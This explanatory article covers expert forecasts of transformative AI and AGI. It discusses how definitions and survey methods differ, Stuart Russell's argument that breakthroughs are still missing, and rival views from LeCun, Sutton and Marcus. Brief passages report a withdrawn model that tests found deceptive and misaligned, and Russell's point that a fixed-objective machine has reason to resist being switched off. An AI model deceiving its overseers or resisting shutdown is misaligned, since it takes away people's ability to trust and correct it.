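# Expert forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and why developers and academic researchers disagree

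## What is being forecast, and who is forecasting it

Forecasts of advanced AI are estimates of when machines will be able to do most of the work that people do, or will change society as deeply as farming and industry did. Researchers have made such forecasts since the field began in the 1950s, usually with little practical effect. Now governments, investors and the heads of AI companies plan around them, and forecasters disagree by decades. Several leaders of the companies that train the most capable models expect machines to match people at intellectual work within a few years. Many university researchers expect it to take much longer, and some doubt that present methods will ever produce such machines.

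In a review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace much of the apparent disagreement to differing definitions. But they add that people who use the same definition, have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often still reach very different dates.

### The terms

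Transformative AI is the broadest of the common terms. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. A more detailed version lists three kinds of system, any one of which is enough:

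- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition
- AI that can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its centre that drives the transition itself

The test is the effect on the world, so a system can pass while lacking many human abilities.

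Company leaders tend to use a looser term, artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It roughly means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, but which tasks, which people and at what price depend on the speaker. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, referred to "most economically valuable work". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the company now defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Brockman, OpenAI's president, applied that definition to the new model in September 2026 and concluded, "I think we're there," though he left others free to disagree. In a briefing before the launch, he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The vagueness used to matter legally, because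 an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had made AGI a contractual trigger. Siegler thinks AGI is now a marketing term. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, reserves the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities and in October 2026 still placed it in the future, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

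*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. It splits general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. On its scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe weaknesses in basic abilities such as long-term memory.

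The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a repeated survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), instead defines AGI by the work a system can do. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human work.

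Surveys of AI researchers have used the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) in two senses. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom asked researchers about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys authors at leading AI conferences, uses a far more demanding definition: HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This wording goes back to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Forecasts made under the first definition therefore can't be used as forecasts under the second.

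AI Impacts asks other respondents a companion question about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when, for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance only by 2116. In 2016, respondents put HLMI about 45 years away and FAOL 122. These gaps are surprising because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every job.

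Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the FAOL question first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, which may have made full automation seem harder. The word "occupation" may also bring physical work to mind in a way that "task" does not. Some people may have forecast adoption instead, although both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake when they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, in a report that language models drafted and people checked.

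A hypothetical example shows how much the terms differ. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that outperforms the best scientists at all their desk work, including reading the literature, forming hypotheses, designing experiments and analysing the results. It costs less than a scientist's salary, but it has no body, so it cannot do physical work such as repairing a boiler.

| Term | What it takes | Does the desk scientist qualify? |
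|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | A transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution | Yes, if its discoveries change the world that much |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Beating strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Only if it is as good at law, accounting and the rest, and is on sale |
| HLMI, older sense (Müller and Bostrom) | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | Doubtful, since many professions need hands |
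| HLMI, newer sense (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, better and more cheaply | No |
| FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | No, unless someone could also build a machine that repairs boilers |

Someone who expects this system in 2030 and capable robots thirty years later could, without contradiction, answer "the early 2030s" when asked about transformative AI and "2060" when asked about HLMI.

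### Three dates for one capability

Even when forecasters agree on a definition of transformative AI, they can mean three different things by its arrival. They can mean when the capability exists inside the laboratory that developed it, when customers can buy it at a price that competes with human workers, or when its effect on the economy shows in productivity, wages and employment.

An AI system can exist before everyone can buy it or use all its abilities, as happened on a small scale with the launch of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave the model first to business customers in one programme, made paying ChatGPT subscribers wait for their own version, and blocked the most advanced cybersecurity abilities in both. Price can also limit the use of a system that already exists. A system that did a lawyer's work for ten times a lawyer's fee would replace very few lawyers.

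The definitions above fall at different points along this line. HLMI has to meet a condition on price, but it doesn't have to be sold or used. The LEAP panel's AGI has to be on the market. Under Karnofsky's short definition, transformative AI arrives only once the transition is under way.

Experts disagree about how long the last step takes. Sarma and colleagues cite economic historians who found that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They doubt that the delay for AI will closely match this one, because software reaches users over the internet almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable system might help deploy itself. Computer scientists usually forecast the capability, while economists usually forecast the economic change. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030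 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

### How to read a forecast

A full forecast gives the probability that the technology will have arrived by each of several years, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2100. The year in which the probability reaches 50% is the forecaster's median, which is the number journalists quote in headlines, but it leaves out much of the forecast. In the 2023 survey, the pooled forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and someone planning for an early arrival needs the 10% figure more than the median. Some forecasts don't include a median. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, but did not say when it would pass 50%.

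A group's "median" forecast can be calculated in two ways. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the middle answer, with half the panel above it and half below. AI Impacts asks each respondent for three pairs of year and probability, fits a smooth curve through them, averages everyone's curves and finds the year at which the average reaches 50%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls this the aggregate forecast. The two methods can give different years from the same opinions. If three people have medians of 2030, 2040 and 2100, the middle answer is 2040. If they give probabilities of 70%, 50% and 3% for arrival by 2040, the average for that year is only 41%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% some time later. One firm sceptic can move the average a long way without changing the middle answer.

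A conditional median needs the most care. It is the middle date on the assumption that the event happens at all. Suppose a person gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and says that, if it does, the median year is 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then not 50%. It is the chance that AGI comes this century multiplied by the chance that, if so, it comes by 2050:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

This person gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, a 40% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2100, and a 20% chance of arriving later or never. Suppose they also give it a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives by 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives overall chances of 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The ordinary median, the year by which AGI is as likely as not, therefore falls between 2050 and 2065, or at about 2057 if the probability rises evenly between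 those years.

The more a person doubts that AGI will come, the more misleading their conditional date, which assumes that it will. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving this century has no unconditional median before 2100, but can still report a conditional median of 2050. In a table of dates, that forecast looks the same as a 2050 median from someone who is confident AGI will come.

The figures in this example are the median answers of the LEAP panel's experts in spring 2026. The multiplication is exact for one person's answers but only approximate for the panel, since the median answers to two separate questions may come from different people. Panellists gave the chance that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI as defined exists, so the forecast is partly about their colleagues' opinions.

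### The forecasters

Developers are the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, together with their leaders and staff. It helps to separate leaders from staff where the sources allow, because a chief executive's remark in an interview is a different kind of evidence from an engineer's anonymous answer to a survey. Academic researchers are people whose main post is at a university or a public research institute.

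The two groups overlap, and people move between them. Yann LeCun was a professor at New York University while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. *A Definition of AGI* lists more than one affiliation for three of its first ten authors. Karnofsky relied on three junior researchers for the 2016 forecast: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic, which Amodei now runs, and Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley.

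Few surveys recruit by employer, which further blurs the line between developers and academics. Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone with a recent paper at six leading venues, which publish work from both company laboratories and universities. Calling their respondents "academics" rather than AI researchers is therefore a common mistake. LEAP's experts include industry leaders, policy researchers and economists as well as AI scientists. LEAP also surveys members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments).

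Some company leaders say AGI is one to three years away, and Kanchwala gives Hassabis's latest estimate as two to three years. The median expert on the LEAP panel, answering in April and May 2026, said 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century.

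## Stuart Russell's argument that major breakthroughs are still missing

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made one of the most detailed arguments for expecting the later dates. He wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig and founded a research centre at Berkeley that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. He thinks such AI could wipe out humanity, but that it is still some way off because researchers lack several of the basic ideas.

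Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that rapid progress did not mean machines were about to overtake people. Several breakthroughs had to come first, and he thought success "quite unlikely" in the next few years. He usually refuses to be more exact, partly because earlier predictions have often been wrong and partly because he sees no single threshold to cross. He expects machines to overtake people in one area after another, and a superhuman biomedical researcher may exist well before a completely general system does. His main reason for not giving a date is that it depends on ideas nobody has had yet. He quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. McCarthy's forecast was five to 500 years.

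Russell usually avoids predicting a date, but at a 2015 meeting of the World Economic Forum he said, strictly off the record, that superintelligent AI would probably arrive in his children's lifetimes. The *Daily Telegraph* published the remark within two hours, with pictures of Terminator robots. In *Human Compatible*, he gives the timeline as "say, eighty years", or roughly the end of this century. He calls this considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's estimate, which surveys at the time placed around the middle of the century.

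### The premises

His reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. General intelligence requires certain abilities, such as real understanding of language and planning over long periods.
2. Present methods do not supply these abilities.
3. More money, data and computing power will not supply them either.
4. Supplying them takes conceptual breakthroughs, and nobody can predict when those will come.

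He concludes that human-level AI is probably many years away, but with wide uncertainty in both directions.

To support the premise about money and computing power, Russell imagines putting all of AI's leading experts in one team with unlimited resources and asking them to combine the field's best ideas. He thinks they would fail, because their system wouldn't understand what was going on around it, predict the results of its actions or know what people wanted. He dismisses charts that show when computers will match the power of a human brain, because "faster machines just give you the wrong answer more quickly". In an interview published by Aventine, he credited recent progress partly to new algorithms, such as the convolutional neural network, a design suited to images. He thought the extra computing power had become useful only because of such inventions.

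Unpredictable timing does not by itself make a technology distant. Russell's date is late because he thinks several breakthroughs are missing and not just one, and a made-up example shows how much that matters. Suppose each missing idea has a 5% chance of turning up in any given year. The chance that a particular idea arrives within ten years is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If AI needs four such ideas, and they arrive independently, the chance of getting all four within ten years is

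0.40⁴ ≈ 0.026

The chance over ten years falls from 40% to less than 3%, and over thirty years it is about 38%. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If one idea supplied several of the missing abilities at once, the ten-year figure would climb back towards 40%. Russell accepts something close to this, writing that superintelligent AI could arrive quite suddenly if a single breakthrough were enough. But he says he is "fairly confident that we have some breathing space" because several are needed.

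### The missing abilities

In the book, Russell names four main gaps: language and common sense, cumulative learning of concepts and theories, discovering high-level actions, and managing one's own thinking. He writes that once researchers have filled these gaps, there may be more, "but not very many more". He gave much the same list in a later interview with getAbstract, *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*.

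On language, Russell asks for real understanding rather than a superficial imitation. In the sentence "She poured water from the jug into the glass until it was full," a reader knows that "it" means the glass. If the last word were "empty," it would mean the jug. Grammar doesn't settle this, so the reader has to know what happens when people pour water. Russell expected a lot from a machine that could really read, because it could take in everything people have written. He told Ford, in *Chapter 3. STUART J. RUSSELL*, part of a book of interviews with AI researchers, that an AGI past kindergarten reading level would shoot beyond anything any human has done.

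Cumulative learning means using what one already knows to learn new things, rather than starting from scratch each time. A chemist who learns that an unfamiliar metal is in the same column of the periodic table as sodium will expect it to react violently with water, without running an experiment. A learner without the concept of a chemical family would need many trials to find this out. Russell's requirement covers inventing concepts and theories, such as the periodic table, as well as learning facts.

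Russell considers planning over long periods the most important of the four. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work involves tens of millions of motor control decisions, and nobody could plan those one at a time. People instead plan at dozens of levels, from small movements of the steering wheel to a week-long project or raising a child. In the plan for a day, "drive to work" is a single step. Russell thought machines were mostly unable to create such levels themselves or move easily between them.

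Managing one's own thinking means choosing what to think about, and for how long. A person hurrying to catch a train, for example, does not spend ten minutes choosing a coat. Russell's description of AlphaGo illustrates a machine that can't make such choices. If someone gave the program the goal of visiting a planet around another star, it would search through billions of sequences of Go moves for one that got there, with no way to determine that none could.

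### The argument in 2025 and 2026

After the book came out, the industry put most of its money into large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), Russell said in December 2025 that these models were unlikely to lead to AGI, meaning AI that matches and then potentially exceeds the full capabilities of the human mind. "We may have reached pretty much the plateau," he said, because companies had used up all the high-quality text. He also called a couple of student papers "word salad" after marking them and concluding that he believed AI had written them.

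In January 2026, Russell discussed reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. He described them as language models combined with older algorithms that search systematically through possible lines of thought. He thought this combination was closer to AGI than a language model alone but probably still not enough, and he declined to say what the missing ideas might be. His gut feeling was that there was a 25% chance the breakthroughs would come before the investment boom collapsed. The early end of this forecast is much sooner than the timeline in his book, although his argument is the same.

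Russell gave the fullest recent version of this argument in a podcast interview in February 2026. Notes on the conversation, *Stuart Russell* (2026), are subtitled "We're Still Several Major Breakthroughs Away from AGI". He complained that nearly every company was building ever larger systems whose inner workings nobody understands, while ignoring the limits of the design. People had told him first that larger language models would be enough, then that larger reasoning models would be, and he rejected both claims. A news report on the same interview, *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, quotes him as saying, "I've never really bought into this scaling argument."

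Russell's technical objection is that companies train circuits when they should be looking for programs, which he calls "massively more expressive and capable than circuits". A circuit turns an input into an output through a fixed set of connected elements, and training a neural network adjusts the strengths of the connections. A program can repeat steps and use variables, so a few lines can cover an unlimited number of cases.

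A comparison in *Human Compatible* helps explain this. The rules of Go take about a page to write in first-order logic, which has variables, but millions of pages in propositional logic, the language of computer circuits, which has none. Variables make it possible to state the rule for capturing a stone once, instead of writing it out again for each of the 361 points on the board at each stage of play. A system that has to learn the same rule separately in many places will need many more examples. That might help explain another gap Russell points to, between people who learn something from four or five examples and AI systems that may need four or five billion.

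But Russell's own book suggests a reply. It notes that a modern processor is a very large expression in propositional logic, or in other words a circuit. The processor can run any program because it has a memory and repeats the same operations. A reasoning model does something similar when it writes down intermediate results, reads them back and continues, and it can also write and run ordinary programs. So the circuit inside a model does not set the limit on what the whole system can compute. This reply does not address the complaint about data, which concerns how a system learns.

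Russell's more recent public remarks have been about control rather than dates. In June 2026 he warned that humanity was losing control of the technology, according to a German news report, *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026). In the autumn OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. Russell commented, "I think it's about time," in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. In neither remark did he revise his timeline or withdraw his claim that major breakthroughs are still missing.

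### The investment bubble

Russell also thinks that present technology can't earn enough to justify the investment in AI, which he estimates will total about $3 trillion between 2026 and 2028. Without major breakthroughs, he expects investors to be disappointed and the bubble to burst. He told Whitworth that the chance of this was 75%.

The financial evidence since then supports both sides. Fortune (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Such growth would be unlikely if the technology had little use. But the filing that disclosed this revenue also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, which Anthropic could meet only if growth continued for years. In *The five most important debates in AI right now*, Lee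 and Thompson (2026) still listed whether AI is a bubble as a question with serious arguments on each side.

A crash would not show that present methods had reached their limit. Investors can lose money on a technology that works, as many did in the British railway boom of the 1840s, if they pay too much for it or if competition pushes prices down. But a crash would slow progress, because companies would have less to spend on computing power and researchers. Russell hopes for such a slowdown, ideally "a decade of respite" in which researchers could redirect the technology towards safe designs, though he expects somebody to build AGI eventually even if the bubble bursts.

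### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell's favourite example of an unpredictable breakthrough is the nuclear chain reaction. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in the *Times* the next morning and later that day thought of the chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes a nucleus and releases more neutrons, which strike further nuclei. He filed a patent for a reactor the following year. Russell writes that the problem had gone "from impossible to essentially solved" in under 24 hours.

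Russell takes the story as a warning to people who are sure that AI will not succeed. Rutherford knew more about the nucleus than almost anyone, but his claim held up for less than a day. When experts say that something can't be done, it may only be that they don't know how to do it.

"Essentially solved" overstates Szilard's progress, however, because he had a mechanism but no element in which it would work. Physicists found one only after the discovery of uranium fission in December 1938, and the first reactor did not run until December 1942. Nuclear power therefore needed at least one more discovery, which Szilard could not have scheduled, and then a large engineering project. This history is closer to Russell's picture of AI, with several breakthroughs still to come, than the version in which Szilard solved the problem in a day.

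Nobody can tell beforehand whether a missing idea will take a day to find or more than sixty years. AI's own history has an example of slow progress. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, suggested that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Russell observed in 2019 that researchers were still working on all of these problems.

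### Why he wants safety work now

In his review of the book, *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson took Russell to be saying that "we still have a lot of time". On that reading, Russell's alarm looks odd, because if superintelligent AI is eighty years away, the next generation could deal with it.

Russell gives several reasons to act now. The eighty-year estimate is a guess with wide error bars, and he thinks it prudent to assume that progress could be quick. He compares colleagues who deny that AI will ever succeed to a bus driver who speeds toward a cliff and promises the passengers that the fuel will run out first. He argues that even a known date decades away would call for action now, just as people would not wait to plan if an alien civilisation announced that it would land in thirty to fifty years. He also expects machines to surpass people in one area after another,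 so systems that are superhuman in only some areas will raise many of the same problems sooner.

The size of the possible loss also matters. Russell told Whitworth that an acceptable chance of human extinction would be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Suppose superintelligent AI has only a 1% chance of arriving in the next ten years, and a 10% chance of destroying humanity if it does. The combined chance is one in a thousand, far above his limit. A longer timeline would have to lower the near-term risk enormously to make waiting acceptable.

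Russell also does not think that developers could add safety at the end. Engineers today usually give a machine a fixed objective, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then fail to achieve that objective. Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them, which would require developers to change how they build AI from the start. He told Whitworth that this was "a long, narrow, difficult technology path" and not the one the industry was on.

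### The argument after the results of 2026

Within a year of Russell's remark about a plateau, AI had done things that he had given little reason to expect. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science (September 2026) in *Why would you ruin your career?* In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, found with the company's AI, Claude. The communities behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, verified that it was correct, as Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported. In software, models now finish tasks that would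 take a professional a full day, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical computer science colleagues would have agreed that it was time to panic if AI solved a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics that each have a million-dollar prize. He has lost patience with people who replace each test with a harder one as soon as AI passes it. Russell is not an obvious example, because his 2019 list of missing breakthroughs consists of abilities rather than famous theorems, but the list is specific enough to check.

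Language has advanced the most. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), Russell predicted that the 2020s would be the decade "where we figure out language", though not perfectly, and that now looks right. A system that can use the research literature and produce a proof a computer accepts is doing more than superficially imitating mathematical prose. His forecast that machines able to read at kindergarten level would immediately shoot beyond everything humans had done looks less accurate, because models read well past that level for years before 2026 without doing so. Either reading gives a machine less than Russell thought, or the models were reading without the understanding he had in mind. If he prefers the second explanation, he needs a test that good readers pass and these models fail. A couple of poor student papers don't provide that test, since weaker or badly used models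 may have written them.

The results also bear on planning, the ability he ranked highest. Proving a major theorem requires choosing intermediate results, abandoning the ones that lead nowhere and fitting the rest together, and a day of programming has a similar structure. This evidence has two limits. First, people still did some of the highest-level planning. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, and Zvi quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Second, mathematics and software allow an unusually clear check on whether an answer works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Many of the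 higher-level activities Russell describes, such as bringing up a child, have no such test. They also last for years, while the agents' tasks last for hours or days, although measured task lengths are growing quickly.

It is less clear what the proofs show about a machine's control of its own thinking. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents ran for the full 88 hours, they used about a century of computing in total. This may be good management of an enormous search, or it may be the brute force that Russell complains of. Either way, it produced a proof that mathematicians had sought for decades. A developer with enough computers can make up for poor use of thinking time by using more computing.

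AI has made the least progress on cumulative learning. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a fellow researcher who said, within a week of the proof, that AI lacked real creativity because it had never posed a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts, which it would be for someone who had named the Riemann hypothesis as the test. But Russell asked for new concepts and theories in 2019, so he can fairly say that this part of the test is still open. Davies (2026), in *mathematics and compounding*, thinks finding new problems is the hardest thing in mathematics and guesses that progress will fall back to human speed once AI has solved the existing ones. A better test would be whether mathematicians start to use ideas from the AI proofs in their own work.

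Learning on the job is another part of the same gap. An employee learns over six months in an office which customers complain and which colleague to ask, but a model does not normally get better at the next task by finishing one, apart from whatever notes it keeps. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that models lack basic learning capabilities, which makes them less useful at work. He thinks it "totally wrong" that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office jobs. But he also expects superintelligence by 2030, so a person can accept much of what Russell says about the gap and still expect transformative AI very soon.

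The mathematical results don't bear directly on physical competence. Russell considered dexterity the hardest part of building a household robot, and in 2019 he quoted the roboticist Stefanie Tellex: "Most robots can't pick up most objects most of the time." He expected researchers to solve the core problems within about a decade. In November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that robots would start folding laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, and he put his median for full automation at 2040 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026).

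A system that can't learn on the job or do manual work isn't AGI in Russell's sense. But it could still be transformative, like the hypothetical desk scientist, so his argument supports late AGI more strongly than late transformative AI.

The premise that scaling won't supply the abilities has held up worst. If Russell's plateau referred to systems built around language models, it lasted less than a year. Russell could reply that the new systems are more than larger versions of the old ones. Developers now have models attempt problems and use training to reinforce whatever led to answers that pass a check. They also let models reason at length and work in teams. Russell could count these methods among the breakthroughs he had said were missing, just as he credits earlier progress to new algorithms.

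The reply has some force, but it creates problems for Russell's argument. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and Russell rejected the scaling of such models in February 2026, before the results arrived. To argue that a breakthrough came after that date, he would have to identify a new idea from the following months and show that more training and computing power could not have achieved the same results. If there was one, breakthroughs now come quickly enough to weaken his conclusion that AGI is probably far away. And if he counts any method as a breakthrough once it succeeds, no result could count against his claim that scaling isn't enough.

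His premise that nobody can predict when breakthroughs will come has held up better. According to Yudkowsky, one week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. But that proof came earlier than forecast, and the case for a late date depends on how many ideas are still missing. With the invented figures used earlier, reducing the number of missing ideas from four to two would raise the chance of having them all within ten years from less than 3% to 16%.

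## The wider dispute over whether present methods are enough

Russell and other prominent researchers think AI still lacks something essential, but they disagree about what. Yann LeCun points to an understanding of the physical world, Richard Sutton to learning from experience, and Gary Marcus to reliable reasoning. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is improving quickly, but expect people and institutions to determine how fast its effects are felt.

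### LeCun on the physical world

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left Meta to start a company, AMI Labs, because he thinks language models are a dead end. AMI builds "world models", which predict what will happen next in their surroundings and how their own actions would change the outcome.

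LeCun gave his reasons in Seoul in October 2026, according to a Chinese account of the speech, IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). Predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences, but most physical events are much harder to predict. A language model can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but no system can list everything that could happen next in a street scene. LeCun proposes predicting a simplified description of the scene, such as where the cars will be, and ignoring details like the movement of each leaf. A machine could then compare several actions by predicting their results before acting.

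His evidence is that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. In late November LeCun said that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, and he backed this up with a simple calculation, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). In a version he has used in talks for some years, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two million bytes a second through the eyes:

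16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as a large language model gets from all its training text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

However, the number of bytes a learner receives is a poor measure of how much it learns. Most of what the eye sees in one second repeats what it saw the second before, and people born blind develop normal intelligence without visual data. Leading models also train on images and sound, so an argument against training on text alone no longer applies to what companies do. The comparison with a teenager learning to drive is more convincing, although the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move.

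The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't contradict LeCun's argument, because he expects language models to be good at mathematics. His argument therefore gives much less reason to expect a delay in automating desk work than in automating physical work. Although he is known as a sceptic, he said in October 2024 that it would take years to get everything in his plan to work, "if not a decade", which would mean the mid-2030s at the latest.

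### Sutton on learning from experience

Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Supporters of scaling often cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. But Sutton calls language models a dead end for superintelligence. They use enormous amounts of computing power, as his essay recommends, but they depend on knowledge that people have already written down.

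He set out his alternative in a lecture at MIT in May 2026, described in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). In his view, the world is far too complicated for any training data to cover, partly because it contains other minds as complex as the learner's own. An intelligent system therefore has to keep learning and forming new concepts while it works. Present models mostly can't do this, because developers fix the strengths of their internal connections before releasing them.

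Sutton calls his proposed design OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving that achieves a small goal. He illustrated the idea with a video of a baby playing. The baby notices that a toy makes a sound, sets itself the problem of making the sound again, finds a movement that works, and learns what that movement does. The baby can then use this knowledge to set itself harder problems. An OaK system would repeat this cycle without a programmer choosing the problems.

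The obstacle is continual learning. A neural network that keeps training on new material can abruptly lose what it learned before, or gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Sutton said researchers had needed a reliable solution for 40 years and still didn't have one, which was the main reason he couldn't show large examples of OaK. He is still optimistic, and has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he calls forgetting "totally curable" and estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

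*The Bitter Return*, a secondhand account, reports that Sutton gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. Although he rejects the industry's main method, his median is ten years earlier than the LEAP panel experts' median of 2050. Their figure also assumes that AGI arrives this century, which makes it earlier than it would otherwise be.

### Marcus on reliable reasoning

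Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. He argues that they do well on problems similar to their training data but do not reliably learn abstract rules that apply to any input. A child who understands addition can add two numbers she has never seen, but a network may have learned only a method that works for familiar numbers. Marcus thinks this explains why language models make confident mistakes, and why larger models make fewer of them but still make some. He recommends combining neural networks with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules as ordinary software does.

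Supporters of scaling reply that an error rate doesn't have to reach zero. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish it 90% of the time. A small improvement per step can therefore turn a useless assistant into a useful one, and 80,000 Hours thinks this is roughly what happened to coding agents in late 2025.

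The calculation assumes that mistakes are random slips, which the model would probably avoid on another attempt. But METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, has a rule of thumb that when a model's average success rate across a group of tasks is 50%, it completes about a third of them every time, a third sometimes and a third never. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes. The tasks it never completes fit Marcus's account better, although a later model may succeed at them.

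Mathematical results from 2026 also partly support Marcus. In OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, neural networks produced the proof and symbolic software checked it, which looks a lot like the hybrid he has recommended. But in May an OpenAI model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture using ordinary written reasoning and no mathematical software, so at least some original mathematics doesn't need the symbolic part of that hybrid.

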